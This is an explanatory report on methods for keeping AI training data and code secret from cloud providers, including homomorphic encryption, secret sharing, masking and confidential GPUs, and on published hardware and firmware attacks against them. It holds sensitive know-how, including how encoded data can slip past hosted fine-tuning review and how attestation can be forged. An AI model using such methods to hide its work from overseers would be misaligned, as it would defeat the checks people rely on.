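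Practical schemes use different mathematics but have the same problem, so they limit how many multiplications can follow one another. This limit is counted in "levels". *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues) gives sample settings that allow ten levels in one common scheme and eight in another. Training needs far more successive multiplications, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

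In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way for the provider to remove the noise without sending every intermediate result back to the customer to be decrypted and encrypted afresh. The customer gives the provider an encrypted copy of the secret key. The provider puts a second layer of encryption around the noisy ciphertext, then runs the decryption procedure as a homomorphic program, with the encrypted key as one of its inputs. This removes the inner layer and its noise while keeping the number encrypted throughout.

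Gentry's method, bootstrapping, adds some noise of its own, but always about the same amount. It works if the decryption procedure is short enough to leave room in the noise budget for at least one more operation. The provider can then alternate between calculating and bootstrapping indefinitely, although each bootstrap is very slow.

*A Survey on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2017) argues that an encrypted copy of the secret key can be handed over safely because nobody can tell it from an encryption of zero. However, the usual proofs cover only messages that an attacker could have chosen itself, which excludes the secret key. A scheme that encrypts a key under itself therefore needs an additional assumption, called circular security, which cryptographers generally accept but have not derived from the standard assumptions.

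### What the proof promises

The standard guarantee is semantic security. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and must identify which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing can do noticeably better than random guessing. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, so that two encryptions of the same message look different. Otherwise a provider could encrypt a 0 and a 1 with the public key and compare the results with the customer's encrypted labels.

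This promise depends on some mathematical problem being hard. For nearly all current schemes the problem is Learning with Errors, or LWE. The secret is a list of numbers s. The attacker sees many random lists a, each with a value

b = a · s + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error and q, the modulus, is the number at which the arithmetic wraps round. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, the best known methods take an impractical amount of time if the lists are long enough. To encrypt, the customer adds its message to b, and only someone who knows s can subtract a · s again.

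Most homomorphic encryption uses Ring-LWE, a variant in which the lists have extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the ciphertexts smaller and lets the customer pack thousands of numbers into each one. All six general-purpose libraries at the 2017 workshop that led to Albrecht and colleagues' standard used Ring-LWE.

The length of the lists, called the degree, limits how much a provider can calculate between bootstraps. A larger modulus leaves more room for noise but makes the secret easier to find, so the degree has to grow with it. Bossuat and colleagues list the largest safe modulus as 430 bits at a degree of 16,384 and 868 bits at 32,768. Their tables go up to a degree of 131,072.

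#### The November 2026 attack

When Bossuat and colleagues completed their guidelines in 2024, nobody knew how to exploit the extra structure. They dropped their separate tables for quantum attackers because quantum computers seemed to offer only a mild advantage. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of the company's Claude model found the algorithm.

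The algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE in a time that grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the degree, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance. That time grows much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had counted on. The attack is still hopeless in practice, because even for the smallest versions of the current US encryption standards it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer that nobody has built. The panel reports no new attack from this work that runs on ordinary computers, and none of any kind on LWE without the extra structure.

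*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives much the same interpretation of the result. Goldwasser won the Turing Award but also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so the panel's statement is better evidence.

Homomorphic encryption may still be more exposed to the attack than the US standards are. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that those standards use fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage at extremely large degrees. Homomorphic schemes raise the degree to gain capacity. The panel's estimate of what the attack requires covers only the US standards, so it is unclear how much difference the higher degrees make.

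*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a text credited mainly to ChatGPT, derives a separate attack that needs no quantum computer. It applies to Ring-LWE secrets made up of zeros and ones. Its running time also grows more slowly than exponentially, but it becomes faster than older methods only at astronomical problem sizes.

Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured LWE, which requires larger keys. Larger keys would be tolerable for ordinary encryption, but homomorphic encryption would lose the packing that makes it barely practical. A provider can also keep the ciphertexts of a run it hosts today and read them in ten years if someone finds a better attack.

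#### When results get out

Semantic security also assumes that the provider never sees a decrypted result. This matters for CKKS, a common choice for machine learning because it handles decimal numbers. CKKS is approximate, and its decrypted values still contain some of the noise. Bossuat and colleagues describe an attack, published in 2021, that recovers information about the secret key from such values. Zama, which develops homomorphic encryption software, warns in its documentation that sharing decrypted results with third parties can leak the key unless the customer chose the encryption settings with this risk in mind.

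A customer that trains under encryption and then publishes the weights shares a decrypted result with everyone, including the provider that holds the matching ciphertext. The usual remedy is to add a lot of fresh noise when decrypting, which reduces precision somewhat.

The guarantee also does not cover a provider that runs the wrong program. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a cloud that returns an encryption of G(M) when the customer asked for F(M). The customer's data remains secret, but the result is wrong, and the customer needs an additional check to detect the error.

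### Functions that do not fit

CKKS offers addition and multiplication, which is enough for any polynomial, such as 3x² + x. Much of a neural network consists of multiplying and adding tables of numbers, so it fits well. The exceptions are small functions between the multiplications. Softmax, which language models use to turn a list of scores z₁ to zₖ into probabilities, is one of them:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

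It contains exponentials and a division, and neither is a polynomial. Another common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary program does this by checking each number's sign, which a provider can't do when the numbers are encrypted.

The usual solution is to replace the function with a polynomial that stays close to it over some range. With two scores, one of them zero, softmax reduces to the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), which turns any score u into a probability between 0 and 1. *Quadratic Gradient* (2022) fits a polynomial to the sigmoid between −8 and 8. The best cubic for that range, in the least-squares sense, is

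g(u) = 0.5 + 0.15012u − 0.001593u³

At u = 4, the approximation gives 0.999, while the true value is 0.982. At u = 12, outside the range, it gives −0.45, which is impossible for a probability. The provider cannot see the error, so it would continue the run. Before the run begins, the customer therefore has to know roughly how large its numbers will get.

A higher-degree polynomial follows the curve more closely but uses more levels. *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (2020) compares several ways of choosing a cubic and favours the one that minimises the worst error in the range.

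Researchers have found ways to avoid some of these polynomials. *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (2024) describes an earlier project that switched to a second encryption scheme to compute ReLU and softmax, then switched back. That project and a similar one trained networks of one or two layers on numbers rounded to 8 bits, at 80-bit security, well below the 128 bits that Bossuat and colleagues treat as the minimum.

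*Felid* (2026) fine-tunes a two-layer relative of the language model BERT under encryption. It replaces softmax inside the model with a function that is easier to compute, and it applies other functions during bootstrapping so that they need no separate step. These changes make encrypted training more feasible, but the customer gets a somewhat different model from the one it would have trained without encryption.

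### One gradient step, encrypted

Logistic regression is the simplest model that shows the whole process. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and applies the sigmoid to get a probability. A lender might use it to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Training nudges the weights to move the probability towards the known answer.

Suppose the customer has one example with features (1, 2) and the label 1, meaning that the borrower repaid. The current weights are (0.5, 0.25), and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, is 0.1. The customer encrypts the features, the label and the weights, and sends them to the provider with the evaluation key. The provider then computes the step but can't read anything in the middle column.

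| What the provider calculates | Hidden value | Levels used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score: features times weights, added up | 1.0 | 1 |
| Approximate probability, g(score) | 0.6485 | 3 |
| Error: probability minus label | −0.3515 | 3 |
| New weights: old weights minus 0.1 × error × features | (0.535, 0.320) | 4 |

With the true sigmoid, the probability would have been 0.731 and the new weights (0.527, 0.304). The encrypted step points in the right direction but is about 31% too long. Over many steps, such errors may partly cancel, because the weights keep moving until the predictions fit the labels.

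At four levels per step, a budget of ten allows two steps before the provider has to bootstrap the weights. The customer could ask for more levels, but that would make the encrypted data larger. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Classification on BERT Embeddings with Homomorphic Encryption* (2022), encrypting one of the training sets at a lower level cut its size from 85.3 to 11.4 gigabytes.

A real training run uses many examples at once. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning based on Full Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) outlines a procedure for this that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The data owner supplies the encrypted data, and the provider supplies the computing power. The data owner packs features and labels together so that one multiplication acts on thousands of numbers, and the provider adds the numbers up by shifting them inside the ciphertext.

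An ordinary program would stop training when the predictions no longer improve. The provider cannot tell when that happens, so Kim and colleagues' method runs for a number of steps fixed in advance, as *State of the Art Solutions for Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The provider then returns the encrypted weights, and the customer decrypts them.

### Splitting each number between servers

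Secure multi-party computation can hide a number without relying on a hard mathematical problem. To hide a number x, the customer picks a random number r and gives r to one server and x − r to the other, with all arithmetic wrapping round at a fixed limit. Each share looks completely random. *Optimizing Secure Decision Tree Inference Outsourcing* (2021) describes the value as "perfectly hidden" from anyone with only one share. No amount of computing, even on a quantum computer, would recover x from one share, so the November 2026 attack is irrelevant to the shares themselves.

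Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each server adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of two sums includes terms that mix one server's shares with the other's, and neither server can calculate those alone. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver devised in the early 1990s, uses a "triple" of random numbers a, b and c with c = a × b. The servers receive shares of the triple in advance but do not know the numbers themselves.

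To multiply x by y, the servers first work out d = x − a and e = y − b and reveal both to each other. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

The servers now know d and e, so each can multiply its shares of a and b by these numbers on its own. For example, if x = 6, y = 7 and the triple is (2, 3, 6), both differences are 4, and the product is 6 + 4·3 + 4·2 + 4·4 = 42. The table shows the shares when the arithmetic wraps round at 100.

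| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum, wrapping at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| y | 30 | 77 | 7 |
| a | 55 | 47 | 2 |
| b | 12 | 91 | 3 |
| c | 68 | 38 | 6 |
| d = x − a (revealed) | 26 | 78 | 4 |
| e = y − b (revealed) | 18 | 86 | 4 |
| xy | 52 | 90 | 42 |

Server A gets its last entry from 68 + 4·12 + 4·55 + 4·4 = 352, which wraps round to 52. Server B does the same with its own shares but leaves out the final 4·4, which only one server should add. Neither server's data reveals x, y or the product. Server A's data shows that x is 4 more than a, but a could be anything from 0 to 99, so x could be too.

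*Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) uses this formula and requires a fresh triple for each multiplication. If the servers used a = 2 again to hide another number, they could subtract one revealed difference from the other and learn how far apart the two hidden numbers are. A training run therefore uses a huge number of triples, and the servers must exchange messages throughout. They can also compute functions that aren't polynomials, such as division and square roots, using protocols made up of many smaller steps.

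#### If one provider runs both servers

Secrecy depends entirely on keeping the shares apart. If the customer rents both servers from the same provider, the provider can add 81 and 25, wrap round at 100 and recover 6. It can do this for every example and every weight, and the customer couldn't tell. Putting the servers in different countries doesn't help if one company controls both. Two cloud brands may also rent space from the same data-centre operator, so the customer has to know who can get at each machine.

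With more than two servers, the customer can set a threshold for how many must combine their shares to read anything. *LoByITFL* (2024) states that the values in one such scheme stay secret as long as fewer servers than the threshold collude.

The triples are another weak point. In *Fast Privacy-Preserving Text Classification based on Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021), a trusted third party creates and distributes them without ever seeing the data. *Privacy-preserving Logistic Regression with Secret Sharing* (2021) adds that the third party does not learn what the servers are calculating either. But it knows that a is 2, so a server that has seen the difference of 4 could ask it for a and work out that x is 6. The servers can instead produce triples between themselves with a cryptographic protocol, but this usually means relying again on an assumption like the hardness of LWE.

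An authority would need the shares from both providers to read such a run. Getting them may be difficult if the providers are in countries that do not cooperate, but it requires nothing from the customer. With homomorphic encryption, even data from every provider would not be enough, because the customer never gives them the secret key in readable form.

### What remains visible

The definition of homomorphic encryption leaves the program C unencrypted, because the provider has to run it. In the logistic regression example, the provider knows the formula for the step, including the polynomial. It also knows the number of steps, the learning rate (unless the customer encrypts it), and at least roughly how much data there is. For a neural network, it would see the number of layers and the type and size of each. Servers that work on shares need the same information.

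The provider knows much more about the type of workload than it does from billing records and power readings. It can be sure that it is training a model, and it can often tell what kind. This would help in applying the November 2026 export rule's exception for recommender systems, since many recommenders have a distinctive architecture. But some use the same architecture as language models, with product numbers in place of words, so knowing the architecture wouldn't settle every case.

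A provider can learn little about the purpose of training from the program. Logistic regression on twenty features might predict loan defaults or pick out people for surveillance. Encryption hides the values that would distinguish these uses, and the customer can keep the feature names on its own premises.

In principle, a customer can hide the program as well as the data. The provider would run a universal circuit, a kind of general-purpose interpreter that takes an encrypted description of the program as an extra input, and would learn only an upper limit on the program's size. But the circuit has to handle any program up to that size, and since the provider cannot see which instruction comes next, it has to do the work for all the possibilities. For a program of n operations, the best constructions need on the order of n log n operations. This adds to the overhead of homomorphic encryption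 itself, which already confines encrypted training to small models.

Albrecht and colleagues define a similar-sounding property, "evaluation privacy", which protects the provider instead of the customer. It keeps the customer from learning the provider's program, for example when a company offers predictions from its own secret model. Isolated hardware, by contrast, can hide both the customer's code and the customer's data without a universal circuit.

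### Masking without a proof

Because the proven methods are so slow, researchers have looked for faster alternatives. A customer could scramble its training examples so that people can't recognise them but a model can still learn from them, allowing training at nearly full speed on ordinary chips. InstaHide, a 2020 scheme for images, blends each private picture with several others, which may include public ones, and then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, producing what looks like coloured static. Its designers argued that unmixing the images would be infeasible, but they had no proof of the kind that supports homomorphic encryption.

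They also published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private originals, each used in 50 of the encodings. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) reports an attack that recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 originals. The attackers trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings shared an original, used it to group the encodings, and reconstructed each original from its group. A second attack can work from a single encoding if the attacker has the public images used for mixing. It fails in a small share of cases, and the attackers could not try it on the challenge, which did not include those images.

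The first attack succeeded because InstaHide is not semantically secure. Two encryptions of the same message should be no more alike than encryptions of different messages, but two InstaHide encodings of the same picture were recognisably related. This weakness may be hard to avoid in any such scheme, because if an ordinary training algorithm can learn from the encodings that certain pictures belong together, an attacker probably can too. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* proves a theorem along these lines for schemes that allow a rich enough range of things to be learned.

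A customer that relies on masking may therefore reveal far more to the provider than it realises, but only if the provider makes the effort to look. Automatic checks are easier to evade than a determined attacker, and encoded data can get past the content review that companies apply to customers' files in hosted fine-tuning.

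## Isolated hardware: its design and the attacks on it

Isolated hardware lets a customer train with ordinary code at close to ordinary speed, which homomorphic encryption cannot do. The processor works on decrypted data inside an area sealed off from the provider's software. Secrecy therefore depends on how well a few companies have designed and built their chips, rather than on a mathematical proof. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks on these chips. All seven require control of the server's software, and four also require access to the inside of the machine, both of which a cloud provider has.

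### A training job from start to finish

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model on a rented server with one GPU. The provider first starts a confidential virtual machine, which the processor shields from the hypervisor running beneath it. The processor creates a temporary key for this virtual machine alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's design, explains that a circuit on the chip encrypts data the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The hypervisor still allots memory and processor time, but if it reads the virtual machine's memory, it gets encrypted data.

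Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting memory or swapping one part for another, and the two main makers of server processors deal with this differently. AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a small security processor on the chip, which runs AMD's own firmware (built-in, low-level software). The security processor sets up a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and the hardware checks the table whenever anything tries to access that memory. Intel's TDX relies on a module of trusted firmware that controls where each virtual machine's memory sits and keeps its records of those locations encrypted. Intel's older technology, SGX, seals off a single program rather than a whole virtual machine.

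While the virtual machine starts, the processor measures it by computing a hash of the software loaded at launch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the software. The provider loads this software and can read it, so the customer has to keep anything confidential out of it.

An NVIDIA GPU can do confidential computing only with a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine, which holds the data before the GPU gets it. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. The GPU and NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine then establish a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that protect the traffic between them. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU signs a report on its own state with another key, which it derives from the identities built into the chip.

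The next step is attestation. The customer sends a random number, and the virtual machine returns two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The customer then checks:

- that the signing keys trace back to certificates from Intel or AMD and from NVIDIA;
- that the fingerprint matches the software the customer meant to run;
- that the chips' security firmware is a version without known holes;
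- that the reports contain the random number, so nobody is replaying old ones.

Most customers leave these checks to an attestation service. If the reports pass, a key broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine also downloads and unpacks the application software inside the sealed area, so the provider cannot inspect the training code.

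The training program can now fetch the encrypted dataset and decrypt it inside the virtual machine. To reach the GPU, the data has to cross a connection called PCIe, which a provider could tap. *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security* (Young and Lugani, 2024) describes how Google Cloud protects the data in transit. The driver encrypts each transfer and leaves it in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of shared memory outside the sealed area. The GPU collects the data from there, decrypts it and trains on it.

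The program encrypts the checkpoints and the final weights before they leave the virtual machine, so the provider stores files it cannot decrypt. When the job ends, the processor discards the temporary key, and anything left in memory becomes unreadable.

Young and Lugani give the example of a retailer that trains a recommendation engine on its customers' purchase histories. The November 2026 export rule exempts this type of system. The provider would see neither the purchase data nor the code.

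### From one GPU to thousands

The H100 protects data well on a single GPU but less well when several work together. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the chip encrypts neither its own memory nor its NVLink connections to other GPUs. The unencrypted memory is the smaller problem because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues consider it hard to probe without destroying the chip.

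NVLink is the fast connection between the GPUs in a server. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results and weight updates over it, so this traffic is worth protecting. H100s can keep these exchanges confidential only by sending them through the host processor, which is much slower. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but tested only one, because the server's confidential mode did not support using them together.

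NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B100 and B200, add encryption for GPU memory and NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests that included training two models of just over 40 billion weights on eight B200s, where confidential mode reduced training speed by 10 to 13%. In this mode, NVIDIA blocks a feature that sends the same data to several GPUs at once. The next platform, Vera Rubin, is supposed to extend the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement.

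Larger jobs run on many servers, and the traffic between them has to leave the sealed area. In an ordinary cluster, network cards copy data directly between the GPU memory of different servers. Confidential computing treats network cards as untrusted and doesn't let them read sealed memory, so software inside the virtual machine usually encrypts all the data first. The Blackwell benchmarks describe transfers between servers as structurally harder in confidential mode but do not measure them.

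The example customer from the first section would have to verify that all 128 virtual machines and 1,024 H100 GPUs were genuine before the run, and check again whenever the provider replaced a broken server. In data-parallel training, a common arrangement, each server works on different examples but uses all the model's weights. A single compromised server could therefore expose the entire model, along with about 1/128 of the data.

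### What cloud companies offer

According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, two clouds, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, had confidential H100s in production in September 2025, and none offered B100s in confidential mode. At the time, both sold the confidential H100s as virtual machines with one GPU each.

Google has since added confidential virtual machines with a Blackwell chip, the RTX PRO 6000, which *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026. They are in preview in every region where Google offers the non-confidential version, and Google recommends them for inference, fine-tuning and scientific computing. The chip has no NVLink, so it suits fine-tuning better than pre-training a large model.

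Google has also made H100-type GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations train a model on pooled data without showing the data to each other or to Google. The most demanding use in the announcement is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Google's servers with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs. That service answers requests from Apple's devices and does not train models.

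The announcement mentions no confidential service for training across many servers. The example customer would probably have to link the 128 servers and encrypt the traffic between them itself. Customers can therefore buy confidential fine-tuning as a product, but large pre-training runs still require some engineering work. The provider also loses the most evidence of a model's purpose when the customer is fine-tuning.

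### Whom the customer still has to trust

A customer that uses isolated hardware relies less on the provider and more on the chip makers. According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware as hostile and trusts only the hardware, its microcode, the security processor's firmware and the customer's own virtual machine image. AMD writes and signs the security processor's firmware. If AMD signed a faulty or malicious version, an attestation based on it would still look valid.

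A customer who uses a GPU must also trust NVIDIA, and outsiders can check very little of its work. Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant components are closed, either built into the chip or published only as compiled code, which is hard to read. They had to piece the design together from patents and experiments. NVIDIA's patents and a talk at its conference differ on which of two small processors on the GPU produces the attestation.

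Who checks the reports and who holds the key also matter. A provider that runs the attestation service in effect certifies itself, and if it also runs the key broker, it could obtain the key. Since 2026, customers of Google's Confidential Space can have Intel's Trust Authority service check the reports before any key is released. This takes the decision away from Google, though Intel then certifies its own processor.

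Finally, the customer must trust its own software. Attestation shows that a particular program is running on a genuine chip, but the program may still have a bug that leaks the data.

#### What the provider keeps

The provider always knows which customers use confidential computing, because the technology needs a processor and hypervisor that support it, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains. The provider could refuse the service to customers it has not vetted. It still measures power and network traffic, and it may also be able to follow some of what happens in memory. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* summarises research in which the host traced which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine used and when. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. These techniques do not directly expose the data, but memory access patterns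 can reveal something about a program.

The provider can also switch the machine off. Confidential computing is designed to protect secrecy and integrity but not availability, so a provider that learns it is serving a prohibited customer can end the training run immediately, even if it cannot read the workload.

### Stolen data and false attestations

Attacks on isolated hardware can expose data, produce false attestations, or do both. In an attack that exposes data, the attacker reads a confidential virtual machine's memory while the job is running. This can happen even when the customer has made no mistakes and the virtual machine is genuine and passed every check.

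A provider that forges an attestation can make a machine without real protection pass the customer's checks. The customer then sends the key straight to that machine, which the provider controls, so the provider doesn't need to break into anything. The forgery must be ready before the key broker releases the key, but a long training run gives the provider many chances, because servers fail and their replacements need the key too.

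The second kind of attack is usually worse because an attacker who steals a signing key that customers trust can produce valid-looking attestations for other machines as well, while reading one server's memory exposes only the data on that server. The stolen key may even come from a server that has never been in the provider's data centre.

In either case, an attacker can target the confidential virtual machine instead of the GPU. The virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU, receives the checkpoints afterwards, and has the keys for the connection between the two. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. Nearly all the recent attacks are therefore on Intel's and AMD's processors.

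### Attacks with a cheap circuit board

A server's memory sits on removable modules that plug into sockets near the processor. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and can record or alter the data passing between them. Memory encryption should make an interposer useless, but Intel and AMD weakened that encryption when they moved confidential computing from personal computers to servers.

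*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original SGX could encrypt up to 512 megabytes of memory and that Intel wanted to support a terabyte. The server version uses deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. This isn't semantically secure, because an observer can recognise repeated values. The newer designs also lack freshness, so the processor can't tell whether the encrypted data it reads is the latest version.

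Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham exploited such weaknesses in 2025 with an attack called Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, they used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected servers. The attack worked on both SGX and SEV-SNP, and on AMD's chips it also let a tampered virtual machine pass attestation. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers had previously broken AMD's protection with $10 worth of equipment, and that Battering RAM got past the defences Intel and AMD have introduced since.

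WireTap followed within days. It used a passive interposer, which observes data without changing it, in a set-up costing about $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers extracted a secret SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type that cloud companies were already replacing.

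#### TEE.fail

In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, the current type of memory. Experts had estimated that such equipment would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

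The team extracted Intel's attestation key from a fully updated machine, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report for an unprotected machine. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so they could run GPU jobs without protection while a customer's checks of both the processor and the GPU passed. They could bypass the GPU's protection without breaking the GPU itself because nothing in the systems they tested reliably tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it.

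TEE.fail recovered signing keys from a widely used encryption program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but that feature does not help against someone who reads the memory connection directly.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a repair. In its notice to customers, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so servers already in data centres will probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

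#### DDRop

TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down, which a watchful operator might notice. DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, uses a device that interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for the device, not counting design work and assembly. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server to install it and can do the rest through software.

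DDRop exploits the lack of freshness. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to put another party's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore everything afterwards. The virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged, so its owner would have had no warning.

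The team also started its own virtual machine and replaced the machine's fingerprint with that of a legitimate one. TDX then issued a valid attestation for software the customer had never approved. TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents the attack on another party's virtual machine but not the false attestation. A customer that insists on this mode is therefore safer once its job is running, but it could still send its key to an impostor at the start.

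DDRop also affects SGX and SEV-SNP. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. The policies the two companies set out for TEE.fail treat this kind of device as out of scope.

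### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks on AMD's hardware do not require opening the server. These are harder for a vendor to dismiss, because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out a hostile hypervisor. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the first of them, Fabricked, in August 2025. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware and misdirects some of the security processor's messages while SEV-SNP is starting. This leaves the table of memory ownership partly unprotected, although the start-up appears to succeed. The researchers could read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the flaw and has since fixed it.

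In November 2026 some of the same researchers, at ETH Zurich, published Mior, an attack that damages the same table through a separate flaw. The attacker also needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team read and altered memory in all 1,000 attempts on a current AMD processor. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine obtained an attestation that described a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, classes the attack as software-only.

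Skyfall, which came out the same week, only exposes data. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google found that when the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves traces of the machine's state behind. They recovered a disk-encryption key, which could unlock the stored dataset in a training job. The test was somewhat artificial because they had altered the virtual machine to pause while the key was within reach, but they say a real attacker could get the same effect with a known technique. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks from parts of the processor unrelated to virtual machines.

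AMD treats both as flaws to repair. It lists processor fixes dated 12 August 2026, and it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The server makers then have to turn the firmware into updates, so a customer that wants protection from its provider depends on that provider to install the fixes. However, attestation reports include the version of the security firmware, so the customer can refuse to release its key to a machine with an old version.

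Nobody has published an equivalent of Fabricked or Mior for Intel's TDX, but this is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's version but gave up because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more about how its chips start, which makes them easier to examine.

An attacker can also divert a connection that combines attestation with encryption, so that the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The protocol for these connections establishes which software is running but not where the server is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects products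 already in use, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | Data exposed | False attestation | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical access, about $50 | Yes | On SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, DDR4 | Physical access, about $1,000 | Attestation key | Yes | Out of scope |
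| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Yes | On SGX and TDX, plus a borrowed NVIDIA report | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access, $159 | On TDX in its default mode | On TDX in both modes | Out of scope under existing policies |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
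| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | As for Fabricked, plus a plug-in device | Yes | Yes | Processor fix in August, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Yes | No | Processor fix in August, platform firmware planned for November |

### The provider owns the building

Intel and AMD leave physical attacks out of scope because they expect the data centre's operator to guard the machines. This is reasonable if the customer is worried about outside hackers, other customers or an administrator working remotely, but much less reassuring if the customer wants to keep out the operator itself. Chuang and colleagues write on their poster that users therefore "must ensure they trust their cloud".

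The remedies that followed TEE.fail rely on the same assumption. Some services now check that a processor is in a recognised data centre, and others accept only individually listed processors known to be in secure places. These checks stop a hobbyist with a stolen attestation key from posing as a cloud company, but they don't protect against the cloud company itself, because its processors pass the checks.

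A provider that uses isolated hardware can't read a customer's training run through its normal systems, but it may be able to by attacking its own servers. The parts are cheap, the designs for DDRop are public, and interfering with one server out of 128 may be enough to obtain the model. The main obstacles are the skill required, the breach of contract and the damage to the provider's business if anyone found out. Much the same obstacles deter a provider from opening unencrypted files, although attacking the hardware takes considerably more effort and is harder to pass off as an accident.

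The decision may not be the provider's alone. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways someone might get the necessary access: data-centre insiders, tampering in the supply chain, and access compelled by law enforcement or a government. Compelled access might still let an investigator reach the data on day 45 of the example customer's run, but only after somebody had tampered with a server.

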